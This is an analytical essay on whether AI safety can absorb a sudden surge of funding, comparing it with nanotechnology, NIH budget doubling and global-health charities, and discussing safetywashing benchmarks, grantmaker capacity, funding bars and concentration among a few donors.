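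Chu and Evans also found that veterans cited famous papers more often as their field grew. How often an author cited them depended much more on the field's size when the author's paper appeared than on its size when the author entered. This is evidence against the idea that newcomers' ignorance causes the problem, and it suggests that better training would not solve it. The results concern a field's size rather than how fast it grew, so a field that reached 100,000 papers slowly might stagnate too.

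Size may not be the cause of slower progress in large fields. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* considers the possibility that young fields try many approaches until they find a productive one, which then helps them grow. The effect of size remained after adjusting for the passage of time, but the analysis could not rule out this explanation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. Molecular biologists have cited the same 1976 paper more than any other every year since 1982, even though their field has advanced considerably in that time.

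AI safety is still small by these standards. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025 at the conferences it covered, close to the table's first column. But safety researchers also read and publish in the much larger machine-learning literature, so some of its crowding probably affects them too.

Shared knowledge about how to measure safety seems limited. Fast recruitment could make this worse, since newcomers without mentors have fewer people to tell them about problems like the one with F1. But there is no evidence yet that fast recruitment caused the current gaps in knowledge.

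### Do newcomers change the goals?

Early nanotechnology enthusiasts such as Eric Drexler imagined building tiny machines atom by atom, including robots that would swim through the blood and destroy cancer cells. Most of the people who later worked under the name did not pursue that goal. *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003) quotes Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the subject, as saying that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and using the name to dress it up.

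Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley report in *Hedging Your Bets* that the United States and the European Union made nanotechnology a priority around 2000 and raised its funding tenfold over the next five years. In a separate study of five groups in the field from the early 1980s to 2005, Grodal found that futurists and government officials first widened the definition of nanotechnology to attract money and prestige. The money drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, some of whom widened the definition further. The futurists and officials then tried to narrow it again because the newcomers threatened their identity and their access to funds.

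A funding boom can also change the goals of people already in the field. In *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research*, Jung and Lee (2013) examined nanotechnology patents filed between 1996 and 2007. After the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, American universities drew more on knowledge from industry, worked on a narrower range of subjects and became less likely to produce breakthroughs than other research institutions. Patents reflect only part of what universities do, but the comparison with other institutions makes the initiative a plausible cause.

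AI safety papers are concentrated in a few topics. The team that classified conference papers sorted the 2,328 on safety into 17 topics, and four of these account for 73% of the papers: interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Only 34 papers were about scheming and deception. *Whose Safety?* reports that safety researchers rely heavily on benchmarks and studies of models' internals, and rarely on evidence from people, audits, or AI systems in use.

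This is roughly what we would expect if machine-learning researchers brought their habits with them. Their skills and conferences suit experiments on a model's internals or test scores, but not a study of how a hospital uses AI. However, the field's established funders and organisations also wanted interpretability research, so the concentration may reflect their priorities. Comparing the topics of papers with and without links to those organisations would help separate the two explanations. The classification team published its data, so anyone could attempt this comparison.

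Growth doesn't seem to have shifted AI safety from catastrophic risks to the social harms of present-day AI, as some people in the field worry it would. *Whose Safety?* makes the opposite criticism, that research on racial harm did not grow along with safety research. Of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research, 30 focused on race.

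A shift in methods is therefore more plausible than a shift in which harms people care about. A shift in methods could still matter a great deal if the most dangerous problems are hard to study on a normal conference schedule. Slowing recruitment would be a clumsy remedy, since a funder who thinks a topic is neglected can pay people to work on it.

### Do people relabel what they already do?

In Slate (2016), a scientist recalled a colleague calling nanotechnology "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". The scientist still met researchers who admitted in private that the word was just a convenient label for work they had been doing for years.

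Companies also used the nanotechnology label loosely. Granqvist and colleagues cite an earlier count by Woolley, which found that only 298 of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories could do nanotechnology. They also interviewed executives at 51 firms, 31 of which could do nanotechnology. Among executives at the firms that could not, 25% claimed the label and another 46% used it with some audiences but not others. More than half of the executives at the firms that could do nanotechnology kept some distance from the label, often because they thought it suggested hype, so identifying a field's members by their label can also miss real ones.

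The best audit concerns research on the risks of nanotechnology, a close parallel to AI safety. In *Nanotechnology* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reviewed 119 projects that five agencies had reported as mainly about risks to health, safety or the environment. It concluded that 22 of them, costing about $7 million of a reported $37 million, were mainly about something else. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

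GAO did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. Officials had put these projects in the risk category because no other category fitted better. GAO asked the White House science office for clearer guidance but later recorded that the office had issued none. By 2010, reported spending on risk research had risen to about $90 million, and GAO found it unclear whether 18% of the projects it reviewed belonged in that category, the same share as in the earlier review (22 of 119). Doubtful projects seem to have increased about as fast as genuine ones.

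In AI safety, the corresponding charge is "safetywashing", presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how easily benchmarks allow this. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on a dozen tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They combined the results using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means that more capable models do worse on the safety benchmark. They reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer.

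| Benchmark | What a high score suggests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used to study how people can supervise AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get around safety training | −0.31 |
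| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user favours | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined tracked capability closely. For comparison, general capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A company could raise its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a larger model and report the result as a safety improvement.

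This shows that the safety label is easy to apply too broadly, but it doesn't show who did so. ETHICS and TruthfulQA date from 2020 and 2021, before the field's fastest growth. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers reframe capability work to please grantmakers, but they did not examine any grant applications. They also blame companies' public relations and a habit of accepting anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research, which would be the fault of insiders rather than new recruits.

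A high correlation can also be harmless. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, which would make them safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues reply that safety researchers should leave that problem to the companies and work on dangers that larger models won't remove. That is sensible advice for choosing projects, but it doesn't mean that using the original test was dishonest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a more capable model can be more dangerous, since GPT-5 might help with a weapon design that GPT-2 could not have produced.

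Later work has supported part of the finding. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, depends on how R-Judge is scored. The correlation was 0.71 for a measure that weights safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised. The second correlation had been 0.85 with their first nine models. Most studies in this area compare only a few dozen models, so their correlations may also be unreliable.

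Ren and colleagues work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, one of the field's established organisations, and they propose defining AI safety more narrowly, as research goals separate from general capability. Grodal saw established groups in nanotechnology also narrow their field's definition after the money arrived. This doesn't invalidate Ren and colleagues' measurements, but people with a different view of AI safety have reason to question the definition.

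Of the four claims, relabelling has the strongest support from other fields, and the incentive for it clearly exists in AI safety. Its extent is unknown because nobody has audited safety grants the way GAO audited nanotechnology projects. If 18% of the roughly $1.85 billion expected in 2026 went to work mainly about something else, that would be over $300 million. The true share could be lower, since specialist grantmakers read proposals more closely than agencies fill in reporting forms. Restricting places on courses and fellowships would do little to reduce relabelling, because professors can relabel grant proposals without applying for those places.

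### Screening instead of slower growth

In a comment on how the EA Infrastructure Fund should make grants, Max Daniel suggested that a movement could avoid the harms of rapid growth by organising itself so that selection, and people's own choices, lead them to the work and discussions that suit them. It would then not need to grow slowly or insist that every member be exceptional.

Daniel compared effective altruism with pure mathematics, where a small minority make the breakthroughs. Mathematicians worry much less about diluting their subject. Universities teach it to large numbers of students, many of whom find it isn't for them, and the most talented move on to the best departments. Srinivasa Ramanujan, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, learned from a collection of about 5,000 theorems that he borrowed at 16. Its compiler, G. S. Carr, taught at Cambridge and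 is hardly known for anything but the book. Daniel doubted that Carr would have written it in a culture that cared only about top contributors. Political parties also welcome local members who will never be president, because they have local work for them to do.

Daniel saw the main weakness in the comparison himself. Mathematicians largely agree on which questions matter and can check a proof, whereas AI safety researchers often disagree about both the questions and the answers. When benchmarks for the same concept rank models differently and few people check published results, people in the field will also struggle to tell which recruits are doing good work.

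MATS found that application forms did little to predict mentors' later ratings. Trying people out on real work in stages should be more accurate, and the route from short courses to fellowships already does this to some extent. But someone who gives up a career for two years of short grants and fellowships, and then leaves the field, may have less to show for it than a mathematics student who drops out of research with a degree that many employers value.

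Screening also can't control who speaks about a subject in public, even if every research post goes to the right person. The economist Robin Hanson has said that AI risk would be easier to discuss carefully if it had only 100 experts and not 100,000 fans as well. If the fans exaggerate repeatedly, people could start to ignore the experts, even when a danger is close.

Poor screening can also keep out people with skills the field lacks. Desai and colleagues borrowed a method that social scientists have long used to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Wang and all four co-authors describe themselves as independent researchers. Hiring managers who rely on a recommendation from a known safety researcher could easily overlook people like them.

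## Can organisations and grantmakers use a sudden increase in money well?

A field with plenty of able recruits can still waste a large gift if its organisations grow badly or its grantmakers have too little time to choose. To absorb new money, a field has to make each extra dollar achieve nearly as much as earlier ones did. That is harder than just spending it, since a museum can add any sum to its endowment. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. In 2026 he argued that most charities couldn't credibly claim to be able to use much more money well. He gave four reasons: effects shrink, many programmes have little room to grow, speed is costly, and organisations break down as they expand.

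### Effects that shrink

A programme often looks best in its first trial. The researchers may have picked an unusually suitable place, and the founder may have checked every detail in person, which nobody can do with thousands of staff. Allardice cites the economist John List's estimate that 50–90% of programmes lose a substantial part of their measured effect when they expand.

One of his examples is a Kenyan trial of contract teachers, whom schools hire on short contracts for less than a civil servant's pay. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied 192 state primary schools. They randomly chose 64 to receive a teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, 64 through the government, and 64 to receive none. The contract terms were the same for all the teachers. In the schools that received a teacher through the charity,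 test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 57th. In those that received one through the government, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The charity and the government had 64 schools each, so the trial is better evidence about who runs a programme than about its size, although Allardice describes the government's version as running at national scale. Size did matter indirectly. Four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Bold and colleagues think the dispute made teachers in the government's schools doubt that their jobs depended on performance.

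The government also ran the programme less well. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary of the trial, reports that the government's teachers had their salaries delayed by three months, compared with two at the charity's schools. They were in class 63% of the time, compared with 73%. The government got its best results by combining higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents' committees that oversaw teachers. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations with this combination, but only four schools tried it, and the government did not adopt it nationally.

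*Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that other studies have also found larger effects when a charity ran a programme than when a government did. This matters to donors because many charities plan to prove that a programme works and then hand it to a ministry.

### Low ceilings

Even a programme that maintains its quality as it grows can run out of places to work. Allardice gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which spends roughly $100–150 million a year on bed nets. It needs places where nets are useful, distributions timed to the malaria season, and partners who can supervise them. He estimated its funding gap at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, not billions.

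The charity has since become more ambitious. In March 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation (2026) listed a funding gap of $415 million for the next 12 months. By October, *Closing the malaria gap* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026) described how the charity could use $4–5 billion of new money over six years. That is $670–830 million a year, around twice the $347 million it raised in its 2026 financial year. Charities have an obvious interest in giving high estimates, but even this one is consistent with Allardice's hundreds of millions a year. A donor who wanted to spend $10 billion a year on bed nets still could not spend most of it.

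### Speed and organisations that break

Donors often expect growth to make a charity cheaper to run. Allardice thinks this is true once a charity settles at its new size, but that fast growth usually makes it less efficient. Technology companies accept this inefficiency and pay for it with investors' money. Uber lost about $31.5 billion on its operations before its first operating profit, and a charity with similar figures would lose its donors.

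More money doesn't shorten some delays. GiveDirectly needs one to two years to open in a new country, partly because it has to get government approval and hire a credible director. It once neglected its relations with Uganda's government, and when rumours spread that it was buying votes, nobody in power knew it well enough to defend it. The government shut it down, and GiveDirectly needed two years to recover.

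In 2020 the pandemic led GiveDirectly to increase the money it gave out from $40 million a year to about $250 million. The money reached hundreds of thousands of families when little other help was being delivered. But the growth "nearly broke us", wrote Allardice, its chief executive. Many staff burned out, and he says the organisation took operational risks he would not take again and was lucky in several places. This is only his account, but he had little reason to exaggerate how close his own charity came to disaster.

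His last reason concerns the organisation itself. In an organisation of n people, n(n − 1)/2 pairs may need to talk to each other, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Problems that were once rare also become routine. If there are 15 serious staff complaints a year for every 1,000 employees, an organisation of 70 has about one a year, which its leaders can handle personally. An organisation of 1,000 has more than one a month and needs a proper system.

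Not all of this carries over to research and advocacy.

| Reason | Field delivery | Research | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects shrink | New sites suit the programme less well, and staff follow it less closely | The most promising questions and people come first | Bigger campaigns provoke organised opponents |
| Low ceilings | Suitable places, seasons, clinics and supplies run out | Experienced researchers run out | Winnable campaigns and credible advocates run out |
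| Speed is costly | Permits, fraud checks and training take time | Supervision takes time, though a lab can buy computing quickly | Trust with officials takes time |
| Organisations break | A serious problem, with thousands of staff spread over several countries | A problem once a small team becomes an institute | The same, and one careless employee can harm the whole cause |

Field delivery faces problems that research and advocacy don't, such as malaria seasons, vaccine refrigeration and fraud by people who hand out cash. But research and advocacy tend to run short of people sooner. Coefficient Giving writes in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that delivering health programmes scales more readily than the advocacy and science it also funds. AI safety is mostly research and advocacy, so large sums should be harder to absorb there than in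 malaria charities.

Failure may be harder to notice in AI safety than in global health. A malaria charity can count the nets it distributes and survey villages, whereas a safety lab can triple its spending on salaries and computing without anyone knowing whether its findings became three times as useful. Coefficient Giving has encouraged grantees to spend more on both. This temporarily compensates for the shortage of staff, though higher salaries could also just move researchers between nonprofits.

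### How many grantmakers would it take?

Grantmakers also need enough staff to decide where the money goes. Ransohoff worked out what it would take to give away $50 billion a year, slightly more than her central forecast for AI wealth. Coefficient Giving made about 1,000 grants totalling $1 billion in 2025, an average of $1 million each. At that average, $50 billion would fund 50,000 grants a year, and each one would need reading, checking, legal review and payment. Leading venture capital firms have about 100 employees for every $1 billion they invest, which suggests that giving away $50 billion a year would take a staff of 5,000.

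| Average grant | Grants a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| $10 million | 5,000 | 500 |
| $100 million | 500 | 50 |

The lower rows assume that grantmakers spend no more work on a $100 million grant than on a $1 million one, which would be reckless. Coefficient Giving's AI teams are a more realistic comparison. Their 43 people expect to commit about $23 million each in 2026, and at that rate $50 billion would need about 2,150 people. Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker moves at least $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million, which would reduce the number to roughly 500 to 1,700, not counting support staff.

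Larger grants save time but make each mistake more expensive. Suppose every grant, whatever its size, has an independent one in five chance of achieving nothing. A funder who makes 1,000 grants of $1 million will almost certainly waste between 16% and 24% of the money. With ten grants of $100 million, the expected waste is the same, but the funder has about a one in eight chance of losing at least 40%. Extra scrutiny could lower the failure rate for large grants, but it would use up some of the time saved.

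Large grants also depend on small ones, because a funder can rarely judge whether a team deserves $100 million until somebody has given it a first $1 million. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, doubts that one organisation can make both kinds of grant well, because a $100,000 grant to a new project needs a quick decision and a higher tolerance for failure.

Coefficient Giving has nevertheless moved towards larger and faster grants. As of September 2026, most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and biosecurity, dated from that year. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This faster process reduces waiting but gives colleagues fewer chances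 to spot a bad idea.

Some people doubt that grantmakers' time is the limit. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a commenter named five organisations that could probably each use another $10 million. The commenter sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommenders investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

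Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money because it wants other funders, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because it is waiting for somebody to review a larger budget. He added that most new staff on his team would work on creating new projects, which takes far longer than answering applications. Coefficient Giving had closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for this. Both may be right, since giving more money to known organisations takes far fewer grantmakers than creating new ones.

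### Can a grantmaker more than double in a year?

Lewars also has a rough rule that no large organisation can more than double its grantmaking in a year. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave a little over $1.4 billion in 2025, so by his rule they could give at most about $2.8 billion in 2026 and $5.7 billion in 2027.

| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | over $1 billion | $2 billion | about 2 times |
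| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | over $1 billion | at least 2.8 times |
| GiveWell | $418 million | about $1 billion | 2.4 times |

Coefficient Giving had already grown by more than 50% in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It may pass the $2 billion in the table, since Berger told Smith at the end of August that it had already spent more than twice its total for 2025. GiveWell's forecast comes from its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Both organisations therefore seem to have broken Lewars's rule within months. The table's rows overlap, though, because Coefficient Giving funds many of the grants GiveWell recommends.

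Promising money is also quicker than granting it. Coefficient Giving set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, but had funded only about $373 million of these grants by 30 November (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Its largest grant ever was for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell did the research and provided $64 million, while Coefficient Giving provided $212 million. A grantmaker can double its giving more easily if another organisation chooses the grants.

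GiveWell has kept its workload per researcher fairly steady. Its research team grew from 38 people to 85 in about two years, according to a GiveWell update (2026). GiveWell directed $397 million in 2024, about $10 million per researcher. If it reaches $1 billion in 2026, that will be about $12 million each. But many of the researchers are new, and nobody will know for some years whether they chose well. A GiveWell employee who commented on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026) said that nobody yet knows how the organisation will behave with very large amounts of funding. Lewars's rule has failed as a prediction of how fast money can move, but it may still be right about how fast a grantmaker can grow without its decisions getting worse.

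### What a lower bar means

A funding bar is the minimum amount of good per dollar that a grantmaker will accept. GiveWell measures its bar in multiples of a benchmark that it originally based on giving cash to very poor people. It sets the bar at a level where it expects to have enough money for every opportunity above the bar, so it lowers the bar when it expects more money. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the bar from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times, which it thinks may lead to about $90 million of extra grants that year.

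The weakest grant GiveWell will now accept does a quarter less good per dollar than before, but the average falls much less. Suppose GiveWell gives $1 billion, of which $910 million goes to programmes that average 12 times the benchmark and $90 million to new ones that average 7 times. The overall average falls from 12 to about 11.6, even though the existing programmes do as much good per dollar as before.

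Coefficient Giving made a larger cut to its bar for global health and wellbeing, from about 2,000 to about 1,000 on its own scale. At 1,000, a dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme therefore has to save a year of healthy life for at most $100, rather than $50 as before. The cut returned the bar to its 2022–23 level.

When two grantmakers have different bars for funding, some of their money may be in the wrong place. Coefficient Giving estimates that its new bar equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, so the weakest grant GiveWell accepts is about a third better than the weakest one Coefficient Giving accepts. Moving money to GiveWell should do more good without any extra spending, until the two bars meet. This was the main reason Coefficient Giving gave for choosing GiveWell when it raised its 2026 commitment from $175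 million to $1 billion. It also expects GiveWell's returns to fall more slowly as money comes in.

The case for spending so much at once depends on whether the expected new donors arrive. If they lower GiveWell's bar to 5 times the benchmark by 2028, a grant made today at 6 times the benchmark does more good than saving the money until then, unless investment returns make up the difference. If the donors never arrive, Coefficient Giving will have funded grants at 6 times with money that could later have funded grants at 8 times. In July it called the $1 billion a one-off surge, but in November it committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria.

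AI safety has no unit of benefit like a year of healthy life, so donors cannot see a drop in funding standards in the same way. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down good proposals in the field. But a grantmaker under pressure to spend could gradually accept weaker proposals without announcing a change.

### When the growth stops

The largest experiment with fast growth in research funding was at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget from under $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Growth then almost stopped, and inflation began to reduce what the budget could buy.

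| Research project grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 24,000 | 35,000 | 46,000 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 20% |
| New and renewed grants | 7,400 | 10,500 | 9,200 |

Applications rose about as fast as awards during the doubling, so an applicant's chances hardly changed. When funding stopped growing, applications kept rising. Universities had built laboratories and hired scientists with the boom in mind, and many of these scientists needed grants to pay their own salaries. As their chances fell, researchers also each submitted more applications.

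Multi-year grants made the stop in growth more painful. Suppose a funder's budget grows by 15% a year and it pays each grant in four equal yearly instalments. If the budget then stays flat, money for new grants becomes available only as old ones end. Those old grants date from when the budget was much smaller, so funding for new grants falls by 34% in a single year, even though the total budget hasn't fallen. If growth had slowed to 10%, then 5%, then zero, funding for new grants would never have fallen more than 13% below its peak.

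Young researchers suffered because those who started training during the boom applied for their first grants after it ended. By the mid-2000s, researchers with a PhD were about 42 on average when they won their first major NIH grant, compared with about 36 in 1980. Much of that increase came before the NIH budget doubled, so the doubling did not cause it, but the extra money did not reverse it. NIH later set targets for grants to first-time applicants.

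NIH still made about a quarter more grants in 2006 than in 1998, so doubling its budget was not a failure overall. AI safety's position is riskier in one respect, because fellowships already produce several trained people for every new job and the field's money depends partly on a few companies' share prices. Those prices can fall much faster than Congress usually cuts a budget.

### Evidence that charities can cope

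MacKenzie Scott, who received a large stake in Amazon in her divorce from its founder, has given more than $26 billion to existing nonprofits since 2019, mostly in large gifts that they can use as they like. The Center for Effective Philanthropy followed recipients for three years, and 90% reported benefits such as stronger finances, expanded programmes and less staff burnout, according to *AI’s new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy* (Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz, 2026). Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz conclude that the early fear that nonprofits couldn't absorb such sums was unfounded.

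Recipients are good judges of their own bank balance and workload, so this is decent evidence that large gifts don't usually do an organisation serious damage. It is weaker evidence that the gifts did much good for the people the nonprofits serve, because a charity that has just received the largest gift in its history has little reason to say it wasted the money, and may hope for another. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz also help lead a job-training nonprofit that would like AI donors to fund existing groups like theirs. And Scott mostly chose established organisations, which could put part of a gift into reserves. A two-year-old research group expected to triple its staff would find it harder to use a large gift well.

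The Center for Global Development's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* makes a bolder case. It notes that the US government disbursed about $50 billion in foreign aid in 2025, down from an average of $75 billion over the previous three years. Large organisations that have handled such sums still exist. The World Bank's trust funds, which spend donors' money on agreed purposes, increased their payments by 42% in one year to $26.6 billion.

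The think tank gives examples of what donors could buy:

- The International Rescue Committee treats about 600,000 severely malnourished children a year. It says it could reach 10 million within five years for $450 million a year, at $44 a child instead of $67.
- Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, could use $4–5 billion to expand malaria vaccination by 2030.
- Paying families small incentives to complete their children's vaccinations in India, Indonesia and Tanzania could cost up to $600 million a year.
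- Programmes that give very poor households an asset such as livestock, along with coaching and savings, could reach 52 million people for about $13 billion.

The plan makes a better case for spending $50 billion in total than for spending it every year. The $13 billion would pay for a single two-year programme, and the think tank says that several other items are one-time or multi-year costs. The first three examples come to only about $2 billion a year, so spending $50 billion every year would require very large programmes of cash or similar support. GiveDirectly spent about $100 million abroad in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years, but Allardice's account of 2020 gives reason to worry about expanding that fast. The staff who wrote the plan disclose ties to some of the organisations they recommend.

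Still, the plan avoids one serious limit, because donors can work through existing organisations instead of building everything themselves. GiveWell has started to do this. It will give Gavi up to $214 million for malaria vaccines, according to Gavi (2026), and its new partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, starts with $55 million, according to the Global Fund (2026). AI safety has no international funder like the Global Fund or the World Bank. Its largest existing channels are universities, government institutes and the AI companies, and each has its own reasons for favouring certain research.

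### Staged grants, reserves and early hiring

A funder can limit its losses by paying in stages. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invites people to start funds that each tackle one problem under a single accountable manager. The first stage pays $200,000 to $10 million over up to two years to develop a plan, and the second pays $10 million to $50 million or more over up to three years to carry it out. Applicants should eventually be able to absorb at least $100 million from other donors. The funder can stop before the largest payment, but only if it has decided in advance what would count as failure. Reviewing grants too often would add to losses, because it is hard to hire good staff with only six months' funding.

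Reserves protect an organisation when a grant ends. Suppose a research group receives $20 million for two years. If it spends $10 million a year and the funder doesn't renew, it has to lay off staff immediately. If it spends $8 million a year, it finishes with $4 million, enough for another six months at the same rate. Donors would do better to ask organisations to keep a reserve, especially those that expanded at the donors' request. Instead, donors sometimes see unspent money as a sign that a charity doesn't need more. The Center for Global Development similarly wants multi-year contracts, to give organisations time to become cheaper as they grow.

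Hiring early is probably the most useful preparation, since new managers and grantmakers need time before they can handle much more money. GiveWell (2026) raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year but directed only $427 million. Timing may explain part of the difference, but a larger research team should help GiveWell direct money sooner.

An organisation that hires before its funding arrives risks having staff it can't pay. In November 2021 GiveWell was aiming to influence $1 billion of giving in 2025, but it later cut that forecast sharply because it expected less from Open Philanthropy. An organisation can limit the risk by first hiring the people whose absence would delay everyone else's work, such as a finance director, an experienced research manager or a second grantmaker. If the money doesn't arrive, it has only a few extra salaries to pay, and the field is so short of experienced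 staff that it could use these people anyway.

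## What does a field risk when it depends on a few funders?

GiveWell cut its forecast because it expected less money from one funder, now called Coefficient Giving. AI safety relies heavily on the same funder, which supplied almost three-quarters of what the field's main funders gave in 2025. That proportion is falling as others give more, but much of the new money will probably come from stock in just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

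### How concentrated is the money?

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding the squares. If one funder gives everything, the sum is 1. If ten funders give equal amounts, it is 0.1. Squaring makes large funders count for more, so one that gives half the money adds 0.25, while one that gives a twentieth adds only 0.0025. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same sum.

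The table applies this to the amounts that Manifund lists for each funder.

| | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2026 forecast without the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% | 62% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Given by all others for each $1 from Coefficient Giving | $0.38 | $0.85 | $0.60 |

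The last column leaves out the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million because that figure is only an estimate. Excluding it almost halves the fall in Coefficient Giving's share.

Other gaps in the data matter less. The list has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, but adding $20 million for it would lower Coefficient Giving's share only to 70%. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. The list also leaves out governments and the AI companies' own research, so Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on AI safety must be lower.

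The list also has separate entries for grantmakers that share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz is providing $29 million, or 46%, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient Giving's money came from the couple, they would account for 56% of the 2026 total.

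### Many grantmakers, one source of wealth

A field can have many grantmakers and still depend on one source of wealth. Suppose that the 2026 funders other than the OpenAI Foundation keep giving $1.6 billion a year, and that Anthropic and OpenAI shares bring AI safety another $2.4 billion, distributed equally by eight new grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 25%, and the sum of squared shares, a measure of concentration, would fall to 0.11. The field would look healthy by these measures even though most of its money came from shares in AI companies.

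But the two companies' stock prices would probably fall together. If their stock counts as a single source, it provides 60% of the money, and the sum of squared shares is 0.43, higher than in 2026. If the prices halved and donors cut their giving to match, the field would lose $1.2 billion a year, or 30% of its income. If the eight grantmakers instead drew on eight unrelated fortunes and one of those halved, the field would lose $150 million a year, less than 4%.

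Giving doesn't have to follow share prices closely. Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its giving over two years even though its assets had fallen by about half. A donor-advised fund that sells its AI shares early and diversifies is also fairly safe from a fall in their price. Founders who still hold most of their wealth in one company are exposed to a fall in its share price, and so are the groups they support.

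TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when checking them mattered more. Whether it would matter more depends on why the shares fell. A serious accident might lead investors to sell while also increasing the need for outside scrutiny. But if shares fell because AI had stopped improving, there would be less need for scrutiny.

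### The case against a dominant grantmaker

Jack Lewars, the adviser to wealthy donors, would rather have two Coefficient Givings than one twice the size. He compares the present situation to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and one buyer. He considers funding too concentrated if no other funder could become a grantee's majority funder when the main one left. That is probably true of many AI safety groups. To replace Coefficient Giving completely, the other funders on Manifund's list would have to more than double their 2026 giving.

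Lewars worries most about how relying on a few funders affects grantees. One programme officer with little evidence to go on can decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. They could easily guess wrong and drop a project that it would have been willing to fund.

A field that depends on one dominant grantmaker also inherits its blind spots. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already funded some of that research. Its main donor, Good Ventures, also turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving considers excellent. For example, Good Ventures may not be a suitable funder for some conservative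 groups working on AI policy.

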